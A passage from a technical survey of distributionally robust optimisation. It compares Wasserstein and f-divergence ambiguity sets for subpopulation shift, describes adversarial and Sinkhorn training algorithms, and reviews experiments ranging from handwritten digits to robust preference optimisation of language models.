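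Squared loss with squared distance as the transport cost gives a similar result. The worst-case loss is $\big(\sqrt{\text{mean loss}}+\sqrt w\big)^2$, which is smallest where the mean loss is smallest, so the estimate stays at ERM's value of 0.1 however large the radius.

### What a change in group shares costs

We can compare the two balls under subpopulation shift by treating each of two groups as a single point, with distance $D$ between them. Raising the minority's share from 0.1 to 1 moves 0.9 of the probability a distance $D$, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between the original and shifted distributions is $0.9D$. The chi-squared divergence is 4.5, as calculated earlier, whatever $D$ is. Neither quantity depends on the groups' losses.

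The table's third measure, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, limits how far any single example can move. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) explains that using it is the same as classic robust optimisation, where each example moves to the worst point within a fixed distance.

| Change in the minority's share | Wasserstein-1 | ∞-Wasserstein | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | $0.1D$ | $D$ | 0.056 |
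| 10% to 40% | $0.3D$ | $D$ | 0.50 |
| 10% to 100% | $0.9D$ | $D$ | 4.5 |
| 1% to 100% | $0.99D$ | $D$ | 49.5 |

The ∞-Wasserstein distance measures subpopulation shift poorly, because even a tiny increase in the minority's share requires moving some examples the full distance $D$. The Wasserstein-1 distance grows with the size of the shift but depends little on how rare the group is. A Wasserstein-1 ball needs a radius only a tenth larger to cover a 1% group than to cover a 10% group, whereas a chi-squared ball needs a radius 11 times as large.

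The entries in the Wasserstein-1 column also hold for groups whose members are spread out, if $D$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' distributions. This follows from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, by which the distance equals the largest difference between the two groups' averages of the same function, over all functions with slope at most 1.

A Wasserstein ball large enough to cover a group also contains many distributions unrelated to that group. At radius $0.9D$, the adversary can move every example by $0.9D$ in any direction, or 1% of them by $90D$. If two classes of images are less than $0.9D$ apart, the adversary can move the images of one class onto those of the other without changing their labels, so that no classifier could tell the classes apart. The chi-squared ball of radius 4.5 also contains many unwanted reweightings, but they include only real examples.

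The first model in the ten-example data has a mean loss of 0.38 and a minority loss of 2.0. Its loss rises by 1.8 over the distance $D$, so its Lipschitz constant is at least $1.8/D$. If the constant is exactly $1.8/D$, the penalty formula gives a worst-case loss of $0.38+0.9\times1.8=2.0$, which equals the minority loss. If the loss is steeper elsewhere and the constant is $9/D$, the worst-case loss is 8.48. If the second model, with a majority loss of 0.4 and a minority loss of 0.7, has a Lipschitz constant of $9.1/D$, its worst-case loss is 8.62. This is higher than 8.48, so Wasserstein DRO then selects the first model, as ERM does.

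A small Wasserstein ball is enough to cover the groups when they are close together. But their losses then differ by at most the distance $D$ between the groups times the Lipschitz constant, so a model with a reasonably flat loss already has similar losses on them.

The Wasserstein ball has an advantage when some labels are wrong. The adversary cannot increase an example's weight, so a mislabelled 1% of the data keeps 1% of the weight, compared with up to 31% in the chi-squared ball of radius 4.5. The adversary can still do similar damage by moving correctly labelled examples to places where their labels are wrong.

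### Inputs missing from the data

For inputs that do not occur in the training data, however, Wasserstein balls have the advantage. *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and Lu, 2025) gives the example of a face detector trained only on images from a majority group. If a missing group is at distance $D$ from the majority, an adversary limited to a Wasserstein-1 ball of radius $0.1D$ can give it a 10% share, whereas an f-divergence adversary must leave its share at zero. The paper describes the same limitation in reinforcement learning, where an f-divergence adversary cannot make the system visit a state that never occurs in the original environment.

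However, a ball that contains the missing group does not necessarily protect it. The adversary has no information about where the group is and may use the whole radius for a different perturbation that raises the loss more. Distance between images may also be a poor measure of differences between people, because lighting and pose change many pixels. If the adversary cannot change labels, a moved example keeps its old label, which may be wrong at the new location.

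Even when the population has not changed, a KL ball around the training data contains a continuous true distribution with probability zero, because a continuous population almost never produces the same input twice. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that KL balls usually fail as confidence sets, while a Wasserstein ball of suitable radius contains the true distribution with high probability. For data of dimension $m > 2$, the radius they derive shrinks as $N^{-1/m}$, where $N$ is the number of training samples. At $m=10$, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. They consider this radius too conservative in practice and recommend choosing it by cross-validation instead.

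The objection is weaker than it seems because the ball does not need to contain the true distribution to give a valid confidence bound on the loss. As described earlier, a chi-squared radius of order $1/N$ is enough. Liu and colleagues also distinguish between containing the true distribution and bounding the loss, and argue that requiring containment makes the ball larger than necessary.

### Training against the worst perturbation

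Sinha and colleagues fix the price $\lambda$ instead of the radius and train a model on

$$\frac1N\sum_i\max_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)\big].$$

Each step of their algorithm has three parts:

1. Draw one training example.
2. Starting from that example, use gradient ascent to find the input with the highest loss net of cost.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input and update the model.

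This is a form of adversarial training, which protects models from small input changes that an attacker chooses to cause mistakes. The usual version limits the size of each change. A neural network's loss can have many local maxima within that limit, so gradient ascent may miss the worst change. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations.

A large enough $\lambda$ removes this difficulty. Suppose the transport cost is half the squared distance, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most $L_z$. If $\lambda>L_z$, then $\lambda$ times the cost curves upwards faster than the loss can, so the objective in step 2 is strongly concave. Gradient ascent then converges quickly to its single maximum.

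For example, if the loss is $\frac12L_zz^2$ and the training example is at 1, the adversary's best perturbed point is $\lambda/(\lambda-L_z)$. This point is 2 at $\lambda=2L_z$ and 11 at $\lambda=1.1L_z$. At $\lambda\le L_z$, the adversary's gain is unbounded.

When the penalty $\lambda$ exceeds $L_z$ and standard smoothness assumptions hold, the algorithm reduces the gradient norm to $\epsilon$ in order $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps, apart from a fixed error due to inexact perturbations. This is the same order as SGD for ordinary non-convex training. The constant includes a term in $1/(\lambda-L_z)$, so the bound gets worse as $\lambda$ approaches $L_z$.

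The algorithm also gives an upper bound on the population's worst-case loss at any radius $w$. The bound is the sum of $\lambda w$, the average perturbed loss, and a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt N$. It is tightest when $w$ equals the average transport cost of the perturbations found. Sinha and colleagues warn that the sampling error may be too large for the bound to be useful in security-critical applications.

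They tested the method on handwritten digits, using a network with smooth activations. At their chosen penalty weight, the objective in step 2 was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. The model had at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. It resisted small attacks as well as or better than models trained with other adversarial methods, but did worse than some of them against large attacks. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

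This guarantee is hard to apply to subpopulation shift because it requires the penalty $\lambda$ to exceed $L_z$. Strong concavity then implies that an example can move at most $\|\nabla_z\ell\|/(\lambda-L_z)$, where the gradient is measured at the original input. Examples can therefore reach a distant group only if the loss is steep or $\lambda$ is close to $L_z$. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, also criticise the method for needing a small robustness level.

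### Choosing the cost

The cost function of a Wasserstein ball determines what kinds of change the adversary can make. Sinha and colleagues give label changes an infinite cost, so the adversary can alter only the inputs. They also suggest giving an infinite cost to changes outside a small region of an image, to protect against attacks confined to that region.

An infinite label cost excludes some subpopulation shifts completely. The adversary cannot change the share of any class, so a shift from 10% to 20% positive cases is outside the ball at every radius. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses a finite price instead:

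$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\kappa\,\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}.$$

With $\kappa=1$, a radius of 0.01 lets the adversary change 1% of the labels. The adversary can then change class shares, but it can also mislabel examples.

In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) study transport costs that are zero up to a distance $\delta$ and then increase. An example can move farther than $\delta$, but only if a nearby point beyond that distance has a much higher loss. For a fixed radius and bounded losses, they prove that the lowest worst-case loss on the sample is close to the lowest worst-case loss on the population.

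The user can also restrict moves to points already in the training set. The Wasserstein adversary then only reweights existing examples, as an f-divergence adversary does, but transferring weight between distant examples adds more to the Wasserstein distance than transferring it between nearby ones. The values in the earlier table stay the same because both groups are in the data.

### Computation per example

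Finding the worst-case weights in an f-divergence ball takes little time once the losses are known, but finding the worst case in a Wasserstein ball requires a separate search of the input space for each example. Sinha and colleagues used 15 gradient steps for each search in their experiments.

However, the examples in a Wasserstein problem no longer affect each other once $\lambda$ is fixed. If the search finds the exact worst perturbation, the gradient from one random example is unbiased. But computing f-divergence weights within a batch introduces the bias discussed earlier.

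| | Penalised f-divergence | Penalised Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary chooses | A weight for each example | A new location for each example |
| What the dual requires | One shared number | One search per example |
| Gradient from a small batch | Biased if the batch sets the weights | Unbiased if the search is exact |
| Smoothness with respect to the input | Not needed | Needed for the guarantee above |
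| Non-convex training | Order $\epsilon^{-4}$ gradients | Order $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps, each with a search |

Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, sample perturbations instead of searching for the worst one. They draw points from a normal distribution around each training example and weight them exponentially by loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost. The weighted average smoothly approximates the worst perturbation. They keep the hard radius and learn $\lambda$ together with the decision, having proved that $\lambda$ can be restricted to a bounded interval.

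Villuendas and colleagues update the decision with a stochastic Frank–Wolfe algorithm with momentum. The algorithm only requires minimising linear functions over the set of allowed decisions, so it is useful when that set is too complicated for projected gradient steps. They tested it on assigning traffic to roads and on choosing a spanning tree, a set of links that connects a network without loops. On new data, results were worse than predicted for ERM but better than predicted for the Wasserstein method. The theory assumes that the loss is convex in the decision, so it does not cover neural network training.

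Sampling takes a lot of computation when the data have many dimensions. In the spanning-tree problem with 350 possible links, each data point is a matrix of 122,500 numbers. Drawing 10 samples around each of 100 training points requires generating about 122 million numbers per step, so Villuendas and colleagues use mini-batches. Ten samples are also unlikely to come close to the worst perturbation, because a random step in 122,500 dimensions typically covers only about 1/350 of its length along the steepest direction.

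### Sinkhorn distances

Sinkhorn DRO builds this smoothing into the distance itself. It adds an entropy term to the transport cost, which makes the adversary spread each example over many nearby points. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studies the penalised version with half the squared distance as the cost. If $s$ is the amount of smoothing, the objective is, up to a constant,

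$$\frac{\lambda s}{N}\sum_i\log\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(z_i,\,sI)}\Big[e^{\ell(\theta;z)/(\lambda s)}\Big].$$

This is the KL formula from earlier, applied separately to the noisy copies of each training example. Copies with higher losses get more weight, but the total weight of each example's copies stays at $1/N$. Sinkhorn DRO can therefore put weight on inputs outside the training set, but it can't move weight from an easy example to a hard one, as an f-divergence adversary can.

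Wang samples from the worst-case distribution using Langevin dynamics. Each step moves a point towards higher loss, pulls it back towards the original example and adds random noise. Without the noise, the method reduces to Sinha and colleagues' algorithm.

Wang's basic algorithm runs many Langevin steps before each model update and needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ gradient evaluations to reduce the gradient norm to $\epsilon$. A second algorithm uses momentum and takes one Langevin step per update on a small batch. It needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ iterations, but the proof replaces the finite set of sampled points with an idealised continuous distribution. The algorithm still converged in experiments with finitely many points. Both methods also produce samples from the worst-case distribution that can be used as stress tests.

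Because the noise removes the need for strong concavity, the transport penalty can be smaller than in the theory of Sinha and colleagues. Wang instead assumes a log-Sobolev inequality, which ensures that Langevin dynamics converges quickly to the right distribution. For losses between 0 and $B$, a standard argument guarantees this inequality, but the convergence bound can worsen by a factor of $e^{B/(\lambda s)}$. At $B=1$ and $\lambda s=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. Reducing the smoothing to get closer to the Wasserstein problem can therefore make sampling much slower.

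Yang and colleagues replace the entropy term with a general f-divergence. The dual then has a separate scalar $\eta_i$ for each example, instead of the single $\eta$ of ordinary f-divergence DRO:

$$\min_{\eta_i}\;\eta_i+\lambda s\,\mathbb E_{z\sim\nu}\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)-\eta_i}{\lambda s}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\nu$ is a reference distribution from which nested SGD draws possible new inputs. The algorithm draws a training example, runs an inner loop to estimate $\eta_i$, and then updates the model. The method allows non-convex and unbounded losses, and its complexity does not depend on the number of training examples or parameters.

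Wang and colleagues apply a similar regularisation to the ∞-Wasserstein ball. They start from a uniform distribution over all points within a fixed distance of each example, and penalise the adversary for departing from it. With the CVaR choice of $f$, the objective averages the loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of perturbations instead of using only the worst one. Their algorithm needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples for convex losses with general divergences, and $\epsilon^{-4}$ for non-convex losses with KL, up to logarithmic factors.

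### Moving and reweighting together

The divergences that Birrell and Shen study allow the adversary to reweight examples first and then move them. If $Q'$ is the distribution after reweighting, the combined distance is

$$D_f^c(Q,P)=\min_{Q'}\big\{D_f(Q',P)+W_c(Q',Q)\big\},$$

where $W_c$ is the transport cost. The combination can be cheaper than either method alone. Suppose the minority's share must rise from 10% to 100%, and the two groups are a distance of 5 apart. Pure reweighting has a chi-squared cost of 4.5, and so does moving all the majority examples. Reweighting the minority to 55% costs 1.125, and moving the remaining 45% costs 2.25, for a total of 3.375.

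The dual form first replaces each example's loss with $\max_z[\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)]$, the highest value of the loss after subtracting a penalty for moving the example from $z_i$ to $z$. The f-divergence formula then computes weights from these perturbed losses. An algorithm can follow the same steps by finding the perturbation for each example and then giving more weight to the examples with the highest perturbed losses. The same $\lambda$ penalizes both moving and reweighting, so the scale of the moving penalty $c$ determines which is penalized less.

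Birrell and Shen cite earlier experiments in which adding reweighting improved adversarial training. They themselves prove that, for classification with bounded losses, the sample objective approaches the population objective as the data set grows. The combined set covers more shifts than a divergence ball or a transport ball of the same radius, but mislabelled examples become a problem again because their high losses can give them extra weight.

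Liu and colleagues combine movement and reweighting for a different purpose, to correct for sampling error within one population. Their smoothed KL divergence allows a small Wasserstein movement before measuring the divergence. The predicted loss might be too low for some possible decision, and they want the probability of this to fall at least as fast as about $e^{-rN}$, where $r$ is a rate the user chooses. At $r=0.001$ and $N=10{,}000$, $e^{-rN}$ is about 0.005%.

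An ordinary KL ball gives such a guarantee if the data can take only finitely many values. Liu and colleagues show by counterexample that the guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many possible values, even if the loss is continuous. Smoothing restores the guarantee, and the resulting upper bound is nearly the lowest that any method with the same guarantee can provide. They also show that the smoothed problem is no harder to solve computationally than DRO with an f-divergence or Wasserstein ball.

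One can also intersect two balls, so that the adversary must satisfy both limits. In the two-group example, intersecting a chi-squared ball of radius 4.5 with a Wasserstein-1 ball of radius $0.3D$ limits the minority's share to 40%. The chi-squared ball excludes new inputs, and the Wasserstein ball limits how much weight the adversary can move over a long distance.

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* combines several imperfect data sources by intersecting balls. It suggests an ∞-Wasserstein ball for bounded measurement noise, a total variation ball for outliers, and a 2-Wasserstein ball, based on squared distance, for data from a shifted population. The 2-Wasserstein ball suits gradual changes in the inputs better than changes in group shares. Raising a group's share from 10% to 20% requires a 2-Wasserstein radius of $0.32D$ (with the usual square root in the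 definition), so the right radius again depends on the distance $D$ between the groups.

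## Measured performance on subpopulation shift

DRO over individual examples can train without group labels, but researchers often use such labels to choose the radius. Someone without them may choose a worse radius and get worse results than those reported. The baseline also matters, because ERM improves too when researchers tune its regularisation for the worst group.

### Typed digits and hard classes

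In their simulated regression with a 10% minority, Duchi and Namkoong compared ERM and DRO with the maximin effects estimator, which is given each example's group and each group's true coefficients. It maximises the variance explained in the group where the model explains least. ERM had the lowest average loss and the highest minority loss, while the maximin estimator had a low minority loss but a higher average loss. The DRO models fell between these two, depending on $\rho$ and $k$. Duchi and Namkoong chose among the DRO models without group labels, using the heuristic described earlier of splitting the validation data by outcome.

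Duchi and Namkoong replaced up to 10% of 60,000 handwritten digits with typed ones and trained linear classifiers on features from a small neural network. The table gives error rates on typed digits for ERM and for chi-squared DRO with a radius of 50.

| Typed share of training data | All typed digits: ERM | All typed digits: DRO | Typed nines: ERM | Typed nines: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4% | 16.8% | 30.1% | 26.0% |
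| 0.1% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 1.67% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A radius of 50 is just large enough to cover a group that makes up 1% of the data. At that share, or 600 typed digits, DRO cut the error on typed digits by 14%. Its largest relative gain was 71%, at a share of 10%, or 6,000 typed digits. ERM trained on 1,000 typed digits had a slightly lower error than DRO trained on 600, so collecting 400 more would have helped about as much as using DRO. When the training set had no typed digits to reweight, DRO changed the overall error little and raised the error on typed sixes from 35.6% to 38.4%.

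The classifiers received no information about which digits were typed. But Duchi and Namkoong tried several radii and gave no rule that would have selected 50, so the experiment does not show that a practitioner could have found that radius.

On the 120 dog breeds, Duchi and Namkoong measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true breed is among the model's five highest-ranked predictions. Compared with ERM, DRO raised it from 3% to 17% for the hardest breed and from 28% to 38% overall. Worst-case methods usually lose some average performance, so the ten-point overall gain suggests that ERM was a weak baseline here. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO acted partly as a regulariser and say it is hard to draw conclusions from the experiment.

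Levy and colleagues repeated the digits experiment with 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits. To make the comparison with ERM fairer, they used labelled subgroups to tune both methods. They chose ERM's regularisation to improve performance on the worst group, and the size of DRO's ambiguity set to balance worst-group and average performance. DRO reduced the loss on the worst group, typically the typed nines, by 17.5% to 27%. Average accuracy did not visibly change, and average loss was slightly higher. The chi-squared radius they selected was 1, far below the 50 needed for the ambiguity set to include the distribution of typed digits alone.

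Worst-group accuracy on the digits improved only a little. Levy and colleagues relate this to a result by Hu and colleagues, who found that ranking classifiers by their worst-case error over an f-divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error rate. The digits classifier fits almost every training example, so its training loss behaves much like an error rate. Levy and colleagues conclude that DRO helps most when the data contain distinct subgroups and users need well-calibrated probabilities as well as correct labels.

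On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with 50 test images each, DRO reduced the loss on the ten worst classes by 5.6% to 9% and raised their accuracy by about four percentage points. Average loss rose by up to 10%, and average accuracy fell by about one point. These accuracy changes amount to about 20 more correct answers in the ten worst classes and about 500 fewer across the whole test set. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much more errors matter in those ten classes than in the others.

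Levy and colleagues also found that the best test results came well before the training objective converged. On the digits, CVaR training reached its best test results in fewer than 50 passes over the data but needed at least 115 to come within 2% of the best objective. Batches of 10 gave test results closer to ERM's, as one would expect from the bias of small batches.

### When a badly served group leaves

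In these experiments, the group shares were fixed in advance. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services where the model changes the shares. A speech recogniser that works poorly for people with a minority accent loses some of them as users. The next model is then trained on less of their speech, works even worse for them and loses more of them.

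Let $n_k$ be the number of users in group $k$ and $R_k$ the group's average loss. A fraction $\nu(R_k)$ of the group stays for the next round, and $b_k$ new users arrive:

$$n_k^{\text{next}}=n_k\,\nu(R_k)+b_k.$$

A model that has the same loss on two equal-sized groups can still become unfair. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, users in one group have the value $-1$ and users in the other have $1$. The model is a single estimate $\theta$ with squared loss, and a fraction $e^{-R_k}$ of group $k$ stays, where $R_k$ is the group's loss. If the groups are the same size, ERM returns $\theta=0$, so both groups have a loss of 1 and 37% of each group stays.

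Now suppose one group happens to be 1% larger than its equilibrium size and the other 1% smaller. ERM moves $\theta$ slightly towards the larger group, so more of that group's users stay and fewer of the other's do. After one round the imbalance is about 1.10%, and it keeps growing. Eventually $\theta$ approaches the larger group's value, where the other group has a loss of 4 and keeps only 2% of its users each round.

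An overall average would hide the problem. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall performance can improve during this process because the shrinking group counts for less in the average. In the example, the average loss falls from 1 towards 0 while the smaller group's loss rises from 1 to 4.

Chi-squared DRO can stop the feedback without group labels. If the ball contains the equal mixture of the two groups, the worst-case loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, whatever the groups' current shares. When one group has a 10% share, the ball needs a radius of 0.89 to contain that mixture. Both groups then keep the same fraction of users, and any imbalance shrinks to 37% of its previous size each round.

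More generally, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group's share of users stays above a chosen minimum if the group's loss stays below a limit. Suppose the group supplies 20% of new users, the fraction of its users who stay is one minus its error rate, and no group keeps more than 90% of its users. The group's share then stays above 10% if its error rate is at most 20%. DRO gives an upper bound on the group's loss, and the guarantee holds if that bound is below the limit. Hashimoto and colleagues say this condition is hard to verify in practice.

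Hashimoto and colleagues use a larger radius than the guarantee requires. Their formula, which Zhai and colleagues also used later, gives 8 for a group that makes up 20% of the population, although 2 is enough. The constant in Hashimoto and colleagues' dual form corresponds to a radius of 16, apparently because it combines definitions of the divergence with and without the factor $\frac12$.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classification task in which two groups started with equal numbers of users. The best linear classifier for either group was 50% accurate on the other, but a different classifier worked well for both. With repeated ERM, accuracy on the minority group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With DRO, it stayed at about 80%, and it was still 75% when the group made up 1% of the data. They chose the threshold by assuming a smallest group of 20%, and report similar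 results for other assumed sizes below 50%.

They also tested the method with people, using text-autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in two estimated dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. Five ERM and five DRO models covered dialect mixtures from 10% to 90%. Paid online workers each copied ten tweets in one dialect using one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. Fifty people tested each combination of system and dialect, for 1,000 responses in total.

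Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to simulate repeated training. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. It slightly lowered both for the majority dialect. If new users arrive at a constant rate, the higher retention eventually doubles the number of minority-dialect users.

The study measured reactions to real systems but did not follow users over time. Also, someone who copies a tweet in a dialect may not speak that dialect. Under DRO, users were more satisfied with the system for the minority dialect than the majority one. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so the training loss did not fully match what they wanted. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the worst group in the ball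 may differ from the groups known to suffer from bias.

### Comparing balls on the same data

Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-squared ball partly because it outperformed other f-divergence balls in their trials. In later comparisons, no ball has consistently beaten tuned ERM, and in several of them DRO gives no improvement.

An early experiment by Duchi and Namkoong amounts to a comparison with Wasserstein balls, although they did not present it as one. They predicted violent crime rates in US communities from 122 attributes, using a linear model and absolute error. They compared chi-squared DRO with limits on the norm of the parameters, as in lasso and ridge regression. For this model and loss, a Wasserstein-1 adversary that moves only the inputs adds a norm penalty, which produces the same family of models as a norm limit. Over 50 random splits of the data, chi-squared DRO had a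 similar or slightly higher median error and a much smaller maximum error. This suggests that chi-squared balls protect better against large errors on examples from the same population, but the experiment did not measure performance on predefined groups.

Unequal tuning and different models make some comparisons hard to interpret. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) includes five kinds of DRO among its baselines for data where the relation between inputs and labels changes. It allows 138 configurations each for KL and chi-squared, 200 for CVaR and 17 for Wasserstein. A method with more configurations has more chances to do well on the validation data. The CVaR method also trains a neural network, while the other four train a support vector machine, a simpler classifier. A difference between CVaR and the others could come from the model instead of the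 ball.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives a more direct comparison on California house prices. The paper trained models on eastern districts and tested them on western ones, with a 30% gap between the two regions. It selected settings by cross-validation on geographic blocks, which uses locations but no labels for the target region. Its own method, LV, uses an ambiguity set designed for contamination absent from the sample. The table gives errors in units of \$10,000, averaged over 100 repetitions.

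| Method | Mean absolute error | Average of the worst 2% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.66 | 27.66 |
| KL | 12.66 | 27.64 |
| Chi-squared | 12.68 | 27.68 |
| CVaR | 12.99 | 27.25 |
| LV | 10.69 | 23.89 |

KL and chi-squared DRO performed almost identically to ERM, possibly because cross-validation selected very small balls. CVaR slightly reduced the largest errors but had a higher mean error. Reweighting may also be unable to represent a move to a new region, so the result is weak evidence about shifts that change only group shares. It does show that protection against reweighting did not carry over to a new region.

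Wasserstein balls also have difficulty with group shares. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tested standard Wasserstein DRO over a wide range of radii, on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA where the minority group also changes. Its worst-group accuracy was well below that of the paper's own method at every radius tested, so better tuning of the radius would not have closed the gap. The paper's method reached 93.7% on Waterbirds and 72.1% on CelebA.

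According to the paper, the results are weak because standard Wasserstein DRO does not model uncertainty about group proportions and uses one radius for all groups, even though small groups have more sampling error. As the previous section showed, a large enough Wasserstein-1 ball contains changes in group shares, but it also contains many harmful movements of individual examples. The hierarchical method avoids this problem by using group labels, so its advantage comes partly from this extra information.

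Wasserstein DRO can still improve predictions for other reasons. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) compared it with ERM while raising the probability of a shift in the test data from 0 to 0.25. Wasserstein DRO reduced the squared-error loss from 1.088 to 0.973 without any shift, and from 1.290 to 1.217 at a probability of 0.25. The gain was larger without the shift, which suggests that the method helped mainly as a regulariser. Comparing it with tuned regularisation instead of plain ERM would test this explanation better.

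### Groups that depend on the label

Many benchmarks define groups by combining an attribute with the label the model must predict. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) does this with the Adult data set, which records the incomes of 47,621 people. White people with incomes above \$50,000 make up about 22% of the data, and Black people with such incomes about 1%. The distribution of education also differed between the training and test data.

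ERM had an average accuracy of 0.55 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.08. Standard DRO had a worst-group accuracy near zero for every value of its robustness parameter, so tuning it would not have helped here either. Group DRO, which trains on the group labels, reached 0.56.

Under both ERM and standard DRO, the best and worst groups differed in accuracy by more than 0.9. A model that predicted the same income class for almost everyone would produce a similar gap, because it would be right for nearly all of some groups and wrong for nearly all of others. A method can therefore raise worst-group accuracy considerably on such data just by predicting the neglected class more often. To show that DRO does more than correct class imbalance, an experiment should include a baseline that gives the classes equal weight. Sagawa and colleagues' results also suggest the need for this kind of comparison,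 because weighting groups equally gave most of group DRO's gain on their two image tasks.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* tests an intermediate approach that estimates the groups. The method starts from TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many synthetic tables, which predicts the label of a new row by comparing it with labelled rows. It clusters the training rows within each class, treats each cluster as a group, and applies group DRO. It updates only 8,320 parameters, which control how much weight each labelled row gets in a prediction. Neither training nor tuning uses the true groups.

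The table gives averages over five binary classification data sets, with four groups for each attribute tested. GEORGE is an earlier method that also combines clustering with group DRO.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Mean group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard neural network | 44.7% | 72.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 46.0% | 72.9% |
| TabPFN | 47.9% | 73.8% |
| TabPFN, all parameters fine-tuned with ERM | 48.0% | 73.9% |
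| GEORGE | 62.9% | 72.7% |
| TabPFN, group DRO with estimated groups | 72.6% | 79.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the training objective. Updating the same 8,320 parameters with ERM gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.3%, about 25 points lower than with DRO. When larger parts of the network were updated, the gap between DRO and ERM was similar, from 20.5 to 23.3 points. However, the clusters separate the classes, so the gain probably includes some correction for class imbalance.

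The gains were smaller and less consistent on US census data, where the task was to predict income in three states. The second DRO version in this table mixes predictions from several subsets of the training data and allows each input to move a limited distance within an ∞-Wasserstein ball.

| Training → test | TabPFN | DRO, estimated groups | DRO, mixed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona → Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
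| Massachusetts → Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| Michigan → Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Arizona → Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Massachusetts → Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| Michigan → Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |

Both DRO versions raised worst-group accuracy whenever the original TabPFN model scored below 64%, and both lowered it in the two cases where TabPFN scored above 70%, which were both trained on data from Massachusetts. Practitioners should therefore check whether the standard model has a weak group before using DRO, but this check requires at least some group labels.

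The mixed-source version did better in all three transfers between states, while the version with estimated groups had the higher average on the five other data sets. This would fit the theory, since a transfer can change the inputs as well as the group shares. But the two versions also differ in how they treat labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Wasserstein ball.

Estimating groups can also lower worst-group accuracy. On a data set of taxi trips, GEORGE reached 52.8%, compared with 57.4% for a standard network trained with ERM. If the clusters do not match the groups that matter, the adversary gives extra weight to the wrong examples.

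### Whose preferences a language model learns

Developers train language models on human judgements of which of two responses is better. The people who supply these judgements may have different tastes from the people who later use the model. This is subpopulation shift if both populations contain the same kinds of people in different proportions.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on such comparisons without a separate model of human preferences. Let $h$ measure how much more the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than a fixed reference model does, as a difference of log-probability ratios. The loss for one comparison is

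$$\ell=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Here $\sigma(\beta h)$ is the modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen response, and $\beta$ scales $h$. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the average of this loss with its worst case over a KL ball or a Wasserstein ball.

The KL version gives more weight to judgements that go against the model's current preferences. Each comparison's weight is proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, which here equals $\sigma(\beta h)^{-1/\lambda}$. At $\lambda=1$, a comparison whose outcome had a 20% probability under the model gets four times the weight of one whose outcome had an 80% probability.

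The Wasserstein version changes the comparisons themselves. If the trained model and the reference model both assign log-probabilities that are linear in fixed features of the text, up to normalisation, then DPO is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. If the adversary can move these features but not the human choices, the earlier penalty formula gives an extra term of $w\beta\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|$, where $w$ is the radius and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ contains the reference model's parameters. This term penalises distance from the reference model, so a larger ball keeps the trained model closer to it.

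Suppose, for example, that all the annotators judge the same two responses, whose features are a distance of 1 apart, and that every ball has a radius of 0.1. The table gives the modelled probability of preferring the more popular response when the annotators split 80–20 and when they all agree.

| Training objective | 80–20 split | Everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.80 | 1.00 |
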